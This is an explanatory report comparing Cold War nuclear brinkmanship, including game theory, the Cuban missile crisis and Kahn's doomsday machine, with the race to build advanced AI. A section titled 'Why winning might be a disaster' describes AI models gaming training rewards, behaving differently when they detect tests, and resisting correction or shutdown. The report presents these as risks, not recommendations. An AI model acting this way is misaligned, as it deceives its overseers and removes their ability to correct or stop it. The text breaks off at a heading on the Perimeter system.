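# Nuclear brinkmanship and the AI race: how far the comparison holds, and the strategies that accept catastrophe on one's own terms

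## The basic ideas of nuclear deterrence and of the AI race

Nuclear brinkmanship means deliberately raising a shared risk of nuclear war to make the other side back down first. The term comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had the weapons to destroy the other and sometimes manoeuvred close to using them. In recent years politicians, executives and scholars have compared that contest with the competition to build advanced artificial intelligence, in which some of the competitors say openly that what they are building might kill everyone.

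The comparison rests on an old question about when, if ever, it is rational to accept a chance of catastrophe because the alternative is defeat, or catastrophe caused by someone else. Nuclear strategists argued about this for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that outweighs its gain. Suppose a government would gain G from an attack, would suffer harm C if the victim retaliated, and puts the chance of retaliation at p. The government should expect a net loss from attacking if p × C is larger than G. Nuclear weapons make C so large that even a small p may be enough to deter an attack. But retaliation cannot restore a destroyed city, so an attacker may doubt that the victim would retaliate. Much of nuclear strategy is aimed at removing that doubt.

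An attacker might also try to make retaliation impossible through a first strike, which here means a nuclear attack intended to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. A second strike is nuclear retaliation after absorbing such an attack. The ability to launch one depends on how many weapons survive, which can have little to do with how many the country owned beforehand. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy 95 per cent of an arsenal of 2,000 bombs. The remaining 100 could still cause a national catastrophe if used on cities. If the attack would destroy all 2,000, the arsenal would not deter it. The owner would also have a reason to fire first in a crisis, before losing the weapons, so a country can have reason to want its enemy's weapons to be safe from attack.

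None of this mattered much while only the United States had the bomb, from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first weapon in August 1949. During that period, the American government proposed to the United Nations the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports one explanation from the literature, which is that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

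After that, American policy was to keep ahead. J. Robert Oppenheimer (1953), who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs, argued in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* that this policy was losing its value. He guessed that the Soviet Union was about four years behind, working at perhaps half the scale the Americans had reached four years earlier. But he wrote that in ten years the lead would be small comfort, because the twenty-thousandth American bomb would not in any deep strategic sense offset the two-thousandth Soviet one. Skill in delivering weapons and defending against them would matter far more than the size of the stockpile.

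During the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, where no attacker could count on destroying them all at once. Strategists called the result mutual assured destruction (MAD). Each side kept a second strike, the ability to retaliate after being attacked, so attacking first would mean being destroyed in return. MAD gives leaders a strong reason not to start a nuclear war on purpose. It protects much less well against accidents, or against crises in which each side uses the shared danger to get its way, and leaders who practise brinkmanship exploit this weakness.

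### Two games

Nearly every discussion of arms races uses two small models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In both tables below, each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Player A's rank comes first in each cell, and player B's comes second.

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. In an arms race, defecting means building weapons.

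| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each player wants the other to yield, and the worst outcome for both is that neither yields.

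| Chicken | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A drives on** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In this game, neither player has a move that is best whatever the other does. A should drive on if B will swerve, and swerve if B will drive on. Each player therefore gains by convincing the other that he won't swerve, but if both try this, they may crash.

The two tables differ only in the order of the two worst outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma the worst outcome is to hold back alone, while in Chicken it is for nobody to hold back. Which model fits is therefore a factual matter that depends on whether losing the race is worse than what happens when everyone races at full speed. For ordinary armaments, losing was often worse. Writers disagree about AI, and much of their disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is.

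Ranks also don't show how much worse one outcome is than another. Two players could fill in the Chicken table with the same numbers, but one who regards defeat as nearly as bad as death will run risks that look insane to one who regards it as a nuisance.

### Who is racing, and towards what

A handful of American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, are competing to build the most capable AI models. The United States is also competing with China. Several of the companies describe their goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI that is far better than humans at nearly all those tasks.

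The step from one to the other might be short. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how AI systems that are good at AI research could help to build better ones, which would be better still at the research. Nobody knows whether this will happen, and sceptics point out that procurement and production are slow. But the possibility explains why people talk of winning the race. A state whose systems improved fast enough might gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overrule all rivals. For instance, it might learn to find every enemy submarine, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through, so that its rival could no longer deliver a second strike. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite for the opposing view, thinks that countermeasures to such schemes could work even against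 a superintelligence.

China's commitment to the same race is less clear than American speeches suggest. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear set on building superintelligence, and they worry that an American sprint to build it first could provoke China.

Events in autumn 2026 show that the AI race is active. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging companies to deliberately slow the advance of their models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed it. The next day President Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation'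 of AI in any form*.

In September the two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes the channel and plans to exchange methods for testing models before release. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Similarly, Washington and Moscow continued to build missiles after setting up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

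### Why winning might be a disaster

Many people in AI fear that whoever wins the AI race will find that their own system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, whereas the danger in an ordinary race is that the other side wins.

Much of the worry comes from how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a central method, they reward a model for behaviour they want. The reward is only a stand-in for their real aim, and capable models often find unintended ways to obtain it. Even when a model behaves as intended, the trainer can infer little about why, since many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. Testing helps less than one would hope because, as Rendall and colleagues note, the most advanced models can frequently detect a test and sometimes act differently because of it.

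Whatever goal an AI system has, it can usually achieve it better with more resources and without anyone switching it off. A superintelligent system with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction, and it might succeed because it is cleverer than its overseers. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Such a system could harm people without malice, just as people who flood a valley for a reservoir kill the ants living there without bearing them a grudge.

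Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, forty per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, though such AI could emerge without prevailing. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none.

The companies acknowledge the danger. When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might "resist shutdown", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. The length of the list is weak evidence of danger, because companies going public routinely disclose every hazard their lawyers can think of, but few have to mention human extinction. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic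 Files Its S-1*, thought that the filing, if anything, played the danger down. The companies usually say they are building the technology anyway because somebody less careful would otherwise get there first.

### From the scorpions to September 2026

The best-known image of the nuclear standoff comes from the same 1953 article in which Oppenheimer doubted the value of keeping ahead. He foresaw two great powers, each able to end the other's civilisation but only by risking its own, and likened them to "two scorpions in a bottle". He meant the image as a warning, and complained that the weapons were piling up much faster than anyone could hope to settle the political quarrel. Later writers have often used it to illustrate the stability of deterrence.

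Seventy-three years later Andreas Kluth applied the image of the bottle to AI companies and the two AI superpowers in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a Bloomberg Opinion column of September 2026. He began with the prisoner's dilemma, in which a joint slowdown would be safer for everyone but each side must assume that the other could cheat. He then decided that this comparison was too optimistic. Players who face the dilemma repeatedly can settle into mutual restraint, as he thinks the Cold War powers did through deterrence, but he thinks AI is moving too fast for that. He preferred the game of Chicken, along with the economist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. His point about repetition is a good one and can be taken further. Players in a repeated game have a reason to show restraint because their choices can be rewarded or punished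 in the next round. A race that ends in one side's decisive advantage, or in everyone's loss of control, has a last round, and what players do in it can't be rewarded or punished later.

The AI race is also often compared to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a similar programme for AGI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the present race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), who collects these examples in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric and the press, and thinks they are misleading policymakers. People who fear AI also make the comparison. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics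 and nuclear war (quoted in full in Common Dreams' *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button*).

Comparisons of the AI race to the Manhattan Project and to two scorpions in a bottle draw on different periods of nuclear history. The Manhattan Project gave the United States a monopoly on the bomb, which lasted only four years. The image of the scorpions dates from after that monopoly had ended, when a lead in nuclear weapons was becoming less valuable. People who say "whoever wins AI wins" assume that AI is in a period like 1945, when one country could gain a monopoly, and that this period will last.

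The scorpion analogy also leaves out a danger, because each scorpion is threatened only by the other, while a misaligned superintelligence would endanger its builder even without a rival. Kluth concedes this when he asks what happens to the old games once the AI models are players.

### Three ways of accepting catastrophe

Accepting catastrophe on one's own terms means choosing a course with a known chance of disaster because defeat or disaster at another's hands seems worse. In the simplest calculation, a course with probability p of a disaster of severity D is worth taking if p × D is less than q × L, where q is the probability of the bad outcome one would otherwise face and L is its severity. If both courses risk the same catastrophe, one should take the course with the lower probability. These quantities are hard to estimate, and a person who already wants to go ahead is tempted to overestimate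 q.

Governments and companies have done this, or proposed to, in ways different enough to need separate names. The three categories used here are this report's own.

One can threaten the catastrophe. The pure case is a doomsday device, a machine that would destroy everyone, including its owner, if an enemy attacked. The owner hopes the threat will deter any attack and so keep p close to zero. The device is useful only as long as it never goes off, so the enemy must know about it and the machinery must not fail.

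One can risk the catastrophe by racing. The racer would prefer to be rid of the danger and does not use it to threaten anyone. In 1942, some physicists on the American bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they were working in fear of a German bomb. An AI developer who expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway is in a similar position. But q is not fixed here, because each side speeds up in response to the other. Both racers can be right that the other will not stop, even though they created this situation together and neither wants it.

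One can also accept a smaller disaster to prevent a larger one. An example is a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have, whether a bomb or an AI. Such an attack makes war close to certain and immediate, while the disaster it is meant to prevent remains a forecast. Oppenheimer knew of the fear that Americans who learned the facts of the arms race would too readily favor "what is lightheartedly called preventive war". Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, but they think an attack would be much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

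## The Cuban missile crisis and the deliberate use of shared risk

When two countries both have second-strike capability, a threat by either to start a nuclear war is a threat of suicide. A government would be mad to carry it out, and its opponent knows that. Nuclear powers still quarrelled over Berlin, Taiwan and Cuba, and sometimes one of them gave way, even though both sides could make the same threat. A theory of nuclear coercion has to explain what made that government give way.

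### The threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that a government can threaten a chance of war even when nobody would believe a threat of war. The chance has to be real, and nobody can fully control it, including the government making the threat. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance" and compared it to rocking a boat. Nobody believes a man who threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, but the companion may well pick up the oars if the man rocks the boat until it might tip over.

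In a crisis, the chance of war comes from false alarms, panic, misunderstandings and officers who exceed their authority. Schelling thought that even well-run governments faced this problem, because calm and competent leaders also have to decide on incomplete evidence and act through subordinates whose reactions they can't fully predict. A hurried decision may also depend on who happens to be in the room. A government raises the risk by taking actions that make these failures more likely, such as sending an armoured column towards Berlin. It can't raise the risk just by announcing that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today.

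In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling pictured two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but if there are loose pebbles and gusts of wind, either can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, because he might slip. On firm ground with a clearly marked edge, standing near it would frighten nobody. His earlier book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper further down, where neither the climber nor anyone watching can tell exactly how great the danger is. A government that practises brinkmanship steps onto that slope while roped to its rival. Schelling may have helped to popularise the word "brinkmanship" but did not coin it, as Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017) points out.

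Schelling also distinguished deterrence from compellence, which means using a threat to make someone do something or undo something already done. A deterrent threat may never have to be carried out. To compel, a government often has to start the punishment and continue it until the other side complies, because otherwise the other side can do nothing. If the punishment is a shared risk of war, the government making the threat bears that risk from the first day, so it can threaten too much. Schelling imagined a box that spins a roulette wheel once a day and sets off a total war if the wrong number comes up. Nobody sane would switch on a box that was nearly certain to start the war, but one with a small daily chance might work, provided that it stops when the enemy complies.

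Threatening a small risk of war also makes mistakes less dangerous. If a government promises certain war and its rival goes ahead anyway, through stubbornness or bad communications, the government must fight or lose its credibility. If it has threatened only a one-in-twenty chance of war, it has nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding war despite its misjudgement.

### How much risk each side will run

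Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, expressed this contest in algebra. Let w be the value of winning to a government, s the cost of backing down and d the cost of disaster. If the government knew that running a risk r would make the other side give way, it would expect (1 − r) × w − r × d from holding on, against −s from backing down. Holding on is worthwhile up to a risk of

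R = (w + s) / (w + d).

Powell calls R the state's resolve. It is also known as critical risk, the highest chance of disaster a party will run before it prefers to give way. It equals the gap in payoff between winning and backing down, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. Powell had already modelled such crises as bargaining under uncertainty in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987), which gave the idea of critical risk a firmer basis in game theory.

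The numbers in the following illustration are this report's own.

| | Backing down | Winning | Disaster | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Side A** | 0 | 10 | −990 | 10 / 1,000 = 1% |
| **Side B** | 0 | 50 | −950 | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |

Both sides think disaster is far worse than losing the dispute. B cares more about the dispute than A does, so B will accept up to a 5 per cent risk of disaster before backing down, while A will accept only up to 1 per cent. B can therefore outlast A without either side being reckless or irrational.

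Now suppose that each day of the crisis carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster. Over ten days that adds up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, which is well above either side's limit. If both sides planned ahead, A would leave after one day and B after five. But risk that a side has already survived no longer counts in its next decision. If B believes each morning that A will give way by evening, it will compare a 1 per cent risk with its 5 per cent limit and carry on. Even A could reason this way, so both sides could run a 9.6 per cent risk that neither had chosen.

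That trap depends on uncertainty about which side would hold out longer. Powell argues that if both sides knew, the less determined one would give way at once rather than run a risk for nothing. Crises happen only when each side thinks it may be the more determined. He compares them to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk, and both winner and loser bear the risk that has built up by the time the loser drops out.

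Bidders in this auction run less risk than they would be willing to accept, because holding out a little longer improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Powell worked through a case in which each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's critical risk is 10 per cent or less. A side whose own critical risk is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. He offers these numbers as suggestive, and they depend on the beliefs he assumed. In the same model, a state holds out longer if its opponent thinks it is tough, and drops out sooner if it thinks its opponent is tough. A determined government with a reputation for weakness can therefore lose to a less determined one. It may also face a crisis that a reputation for toughness would have prevented, and something like this seems to have happened to John F. Kennedy.

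### The quarantine

*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) retells the Cuban missile crisis from the published histories and then models it as a game of Chicken played day by day. In the late summer and early autumn of 1962, the Soviet Union secretly began installing about 40 nuclear missiles in Cuba. Some had a range of 1,100 miles, enough to reach Washington, and others could have reached most large American cities. American reconnaissance had found only four working missiles in the Soviet Union that could do so. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, planned to reveal the missiles in November and use them to back an ultimatum over West Berlin. He had judged Kennedy weak after their 1961 meeting in Vienna and the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba that year, and he expected Kennedy to accept the missiles once they were in place.

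On 16 October Kennedy saw photographs of the launch sites. His advisers, a group later known as ExComm, at first considered only attacks: a strike on the missiles, a wider air strike or an invasion. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought the missiles did not change the military balance at all but were still a serious political problem. He proposed a naval blockade, which won a straw vote 11 to 6 on 20 October. Kennedy announced it two days later. Because a blockade legally required a declaration of war, he called it a quarantine.

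The quarantine put American warships in the path of Soviet ones and kept them there, though it could not remove the missiles already in Cuba. It is a good example of Schelling's threat because it was a modest step that Kennedy could plausibly take, and it exposed both countries to whatever might go wrong at sea. Kennedy didn't fully control even the blockade. McNamara explicitly instructed the navy to use a gentler procedure than usual, but it mostly followed its standard one.

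The Soviet side was closer to giving way than the Americans knew. On 22 October, before Kennedy's television address, the Presidium, the top Soviet decision-making body, decided not to let the crisis lead to war. By the 25th it was ready to withdraw the missiles if the Americans promised not to invade Cuba, but it also wanted to "look around" for a better deal. On Friday the 26th Khrushchev privately offered Kennedy those terms. On Saturday he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. The US navy's mild enforcement of the blockade seems to have encouraged him. It had boarded one freighter and let it go after a cursory inspection. The American columnist Walter Lippmann had also suggested such a swap in print.

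In Powell's terms, Khrushchev took American restraint as evidence that Kennedy would accept less risk than he had feared, and so demanded more. As a result, the most dangerous day of the crisis came after the Soviet leadership had decided in principle to withdraw, when the two governments were largely bargaining over terms.

### What nobody ordered on 27 October

That Saturday a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba after a local commander read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. A second U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Fidel Castro told Cuban gunners to fire on every American plane over the island and refused when the Soviet ambassador asked him to withdraw the order.

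The American navy warned the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface near the quarantine line, not knowing that it carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. The crew considered firing the torpedo, but their rules required three officers to agree, and only two did. The story became public in 2002 at a conference in Havana, where Vadim Orlov, a member of the crew, said the officer who refused was Vasili Arkhipov, who had died in 1999. The details deserve some caution because the argument was private and the account came forty years later.

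In Washington, ExComm was planning an air strike for Monday or Tuesday, and members expected an invasion to follow. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, said, "We haven't got but one more day."

In Schelling's theory, accidents like these make the threat believable. If both leaders had been in full control, neither could have frightened the other by prolonging the crisis. But Schelling defined brinkmanship as creating a *recognisable* risk, and the leaders were unaware of much of the risk they were running. Hidden dangers make war more likely without adding to the pressure on whoever is unaware of them. The Americans, for example, did not know about the torpedo, so it could not make them more careful.

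Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, argue that Schelling and his successors explain how a suicidal threat can be credible by taking the decision out of human hands, as if an accident led automatically to war. But somebody has to choose how to respond to an accident. Kennedy did not bomb Cuba in return for the lost U-2, and Khrushchev merely protested about the stray one. Pauly and McDermott conclude that much of the danger lies in the person choosing. Leaders may overreact to an accident, lose control of their anger or humiliation, or mistake a subordinate's action for an enemy's deliberate act. Because each side knows that the other's leader has such weaknesses, it can fear an irrational nuclear response, and that fear strengthens the threat.

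Their account fits 27 October better than the picture of two climbers slipping on gravel. It also makes the risk even harder to estimate, since people differ greatly in self-control and may not know how they will react until it happens. Schelling did allow for panic and for the limits of leaders under stress, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis. Still, a leader who wants to manipulate risk has to guess how a frightened stranger will behave and may also misjudge his own reactions.

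### The secret trade

On Saturday evening the president's brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and gave him the American terms. The Soviet Union would remove its missiles and bombers from Cuba, and the United States would promise not to invade. It would also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey after a few months, but would withdraw this part of the offer if the Soviets mentioned it in public. The Americans wanted an answer within 12 to 24 hours. The next morning Soviet radio broadcast Khrushchev's announcement that he was dismantling the missiles.

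In exchange for the Soviet withdrawal, Kennedy secretly agreed to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The concession was small, because the Jupiters were obsolete and the Americans already wanted to replace them with a missile submarine in the Mediterranean, though the Turkish government valued them as a sign of American commitment. Still, Kennedy made it to end the risk. While the trade stayed secret, outsiders had little reason to doubt that Kennedy had simply held his nerve and Khrushchev had lost his. The crisis doesn't show that firmness alone makes an opponent give way, because Kennedy combined firmness with a concession.

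Dixit and colleagues note that Khrushchev apparently decided to withdraw before he received the message Robert Kennedy had given to Dobrynin. If so, the Jupiter offer strengthened a decision he had already made, and fear of war probably did more to produce that decision, which counts in Schelling's favour.

Khrushchev may have feared military defeat as well as slipping into nuclear war. The United States had a vast lead in nuclear weapons and was planning an attack on Cuba, close to its own shores. The standard accounts of brinkmanship leave out the balance of military strength almost entirely. Powell himself later wrote, in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), that they do so largely by assumption, and he built a model in which governments trade military power against risk. We can't tell from the crisis how far Khrushchev would have held out against a country that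 threatened the same risk but had no hope of winning a war over Cuba.

### What the odds of war would mean

On the day the quarantine began, Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at 20 per cent. Others attribute to him a later estimate of "between one out of three and even". Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst on one of the crisis working groups, remembered that he and his immediate superiors had put it between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, because they thought the Soviet Union was so outgunned that Khrushchev would have to back down. Ellsberg was astonished to hear much higher figures from senior officials, but he later accepted them because his group had not known how much control the leaders were losing.

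Under Powell's formula, the high estimates look strange as risks that Kennedy willingly ran. A critical risk of one in three would mean that the gap between winning and backing down was a third as large as the gap between winning and nuclear disaster. Hardly anyone could believe that about missiles in Cuba. Perhaps Kennedy meant any war with the Soviet Union, including one that stopped short of nuclear weapons. Or he may have discovered these odds only halfway through the crisis, without ever having set out to accept them. His behaviour in the second week suggests this, since he kept choosing the mildest option that ExComm discussed.

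Dixit and colleagues tried to calculate the risk using a game with a step for each of the thirteen days. Each leader knows how terrible disaster would be for himself but can only guess how terrible it would be for the other. If neither concedes on a given day, disaster follows with a probability that Dixit and colleagues set at 1 per cent on 16 October, 20 per cent on the 24th, 75 per cent on the 27th and 100 per cent on the 28th. Weaker leaders concede early, so those who remain are increasingly stubborn. Over the whole game, the chance of disaster is about 58 per cent.

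Dixit and colleagues say frankly that their inputs are informed guesses, and the results depend mostly on those guesses. They chose the figures for the middle of the crisis to match Kennedy's reported estimates, so the result cannot confirm those estimates. They also treated an American invasion as certain to end in catastrophe. In their main version, disaster is at most ten times as bad as losing. Under Powell's formula, even the most cautious leader in their game would therefore have a critical risk of 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Leaders who fear nuclear war so little will naturally come close to it. When Dixit and colleagues let disaster be up to twenty times as bad, their results did not change much, and the most cautious leader would still accept a risk of nearly 10 per cent. In the illustration above, the gap between backing down and disaster was 99 times the gap between backing down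 and winning for side A.

Their model is more useful for showing why a crisis becomes more dangerous as it goes on. By the last days, the leaders most likely to compromise have already dropped out, and the machinery is least under control.

### Does brinkmanship pay?

A single crisis can't settle whether brinkmanship works, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many. Their results disagree.

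Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to coercing other states. Coercion works best, they say, when the target expects to lose anyway or can't bear the consequences of resisting, and nuclear weapons are of little use for taking territory. In a 2013 statistical study of more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force others to change course, they found that states with nuclear weapons were no more likely to succeed than states without them.

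Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion in the same year. He studied 52 pairings of opponents from twenty crises between nuclear powers and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. He explains this by the logic of brinkmanship. A country that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war has a smaller d in Powell's formula, so its critical risk is higher and it can hold out longer.

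The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared states with the bomb to states without it, and looked only at attempts to compel. Kroenig compared nuclear states with one another, and a state could win in his data by keeping something it already had. It's quite possible that the bomb rarely helps its owner take things, while a larger arsenal helps in a dispute between two nuclear states. But twenty crises are a small sample. The United States was the better-armed side in many of them and had other advantages too, so the effect of its warheads is hard to isolate even with statistical controls.

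A deeper difficulty is that the recorded crises are not a fair sample of nuclear threats. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) lists selection effects among the field's problems, along with the choice of cases and comparisons. In Powell's theory, a state never starts a crisis if its opponent would obviously hold out longer, so the strongest threats produce no crises for researchers to count. Most of the recorded cases would then be ones in which somebody misjudged. Both studies tried to correct for selection, but no correction can do much to account for challenges that governments never made.

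Leading American officials in 1962 appear to have thought in Schelling's terms. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose conclusions Powell quotes, found that they believed nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded decision to start one, accepted some risk of it, and consciously manipulated that risk to influence Soviet choices. Trachtenberg has nevertheless attacked the idea of inadvertent war, which *RJISSF Policy Roundtable II-5* describes as the basis of Schelling's strategy. He objects that the idea rests largely on one reading of how the great powers stumbled into war in July 1914. His objection is compatible with his findings about 1962, because officials who believe they could lose control of events will give way to avoid it, even if historians later decide that wars don't begin like that.

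Shared risk can also weaken the side that relies on it. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, modelled a defender who must decide whether to fight a conventional war that might turn nuclear by accident. The danger makes fighting less attractive to both the challenger and the defender. Nuclear risk may therefore be a poor substitute for troops, since the defender could need a larger conventional army before he is willing to fight at all.

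In Schram's model, the danger depends largely on how long the fighting lasts. If the defender's chance of winning is p, the war ends conventionally at a rate proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 when the sides are evenly matched and about 11 when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning. If the nuclear hazard is small, the even contest is therefore nearly three times as likely to end in a nuclear exchange. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so quickly and forcefully.

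His conclusion conflicts with the advice that Dixit and colleagues draw from Cuba, which is to start small and raise the risk gradually. Gradual pressure gives the other side time to realize it wants to give way, but it also leaves more time for incidents in which a crew argues over whether to fire a torpedo. The slower course still looks better for October 1962, because the quick alternative was an attack on missile sites with Soviet soldiers and nuclear weapons nearby. The Presidium had twice drafted orders allowing its commander in Cuba to use short-range nuclear weapons against an invasion, but cancelled them before sending them.

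### Skill or luck

Both leaders deserve some credit for the outcome. Kennedy chose the quarantine over an air strike, overruled his military chiefs and offered a way out that Khrushchev could accept. Khrushchev stopped the ships carrying the longer-range missiles and accepted the loss of prestige when the danger grew. But they could manage only the dangers they knew about, and Kennedy did not know that B-59 had a nuclear torpedo. It was luck that the officer who refused was aboard that submarine.

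Survival also doesn't show that the risk was low. Schelling observed that someone who survives a game of Russian roulette has no reason to decide that it isn't dangerous. Suppose a historian thinks the crisis was equally likely to have carried a 1 per cent or a 33 per cent risk of nuclear war. The world survives 99 per cent of the time in the first case and 67 per cent of the time in the second. After learning that there was no war, the historian should put the probability of the lower risk at only about 60 per cent, up from 50. Even that shift is open to question, because a large enough war would have left no historians to make the calculation.

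The longer record is more informative. If each of Kroenig's twenty crises had carried a one-in-three risk, the chance of getting through them all would have been about 1 in 3,300, so the typical crisis was surely much safer. But the chance of surviving all twenty is 82 per cent if each carried a 1 per cent risk and still 36 per cent if each carried 5 per cent, so their survival is only weak evidence for the lower figure. Hellman, who applies engineers' methods of risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, thinks estimates can be useful even if they are accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred. He also warns that crises differ by degrees and that it is often hard to say which of two was more dangerous. Twenty crises without a nuclear war could easily include nineteen mild ones and one that very nearly ended in catastrophe.

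## Doomsday machines, the Soviet Perimeter system and threats of self-destruction

In October 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev could each end the danger by giving way, and both eventually gave some ground. Some strategies are designed to remove that option. A government arranges in advance for a catastrophe that no sane leader would choose when the moment came, so that its enemies can't count on restraint.

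### Kahn's machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American think tank RAND, described the purest version of a doomsday machine in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). Air Force Magazine later printed the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn imagined that for $10 billion the United States could build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. It would sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors across the country. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set it off.

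Kahn's machine makes retaliation nearly certain and as destructive as possible. He imagined it to show that if the only aim is to deter an attack, as was commonly assumed, such a machine is the ideal weapon.

According to a summary by the Hudson Institute, which he helped to found, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident and controllable. The doomsday machine does very well on the first three. It is also cheap, since $10 billion was less than a quarter of annual US defence spending at the time. It might be fairly safe from accidents, though Kahn mentioned coding errors as an important exception. But nobody can control it. If deterrence fails through a mistake or a madman, Kahn wrote, the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically".

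Giving the leaders a switch would not have satisfied him, because he thought no country would pay billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world. He also thought most decision-makers would accept near-surrender or a large risk of surprise attack rather than buy the machine. He had once avoided discussing the idea in case a colonel wrote an official requirement for it, but when he did ask people, he was surprised that they all rejected it.

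Kahn then imagined using the machine to deter lesser offences. The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and a well-informed computer would blow up the world at the first violation. The Soviet Union would hurry to build a machine with a code of its own. The first paragraph of each code would presumably forbid the other side from building a doomsday machine, so the two machines could not safely coexist. A binding commitment helps the side that makes it first, provided that the rival learns of it in time and has not just made one as well.

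Kahn worried more about a milder variant, which he called a Homicide Pact, in which a failure of deterrence automatically leads each country to destroy the other. This is close to mutual assured destruction. He observed that practical men preferred it because at least the enemy's weapons, not their own, would kill them. He thought it dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

He was confident that neither superpower would build a doomsday machine, partly because both had a lot to lose. That reasoning is less reassuring when a government expects to lose everything anyway.

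### How Perimeter is reported to work

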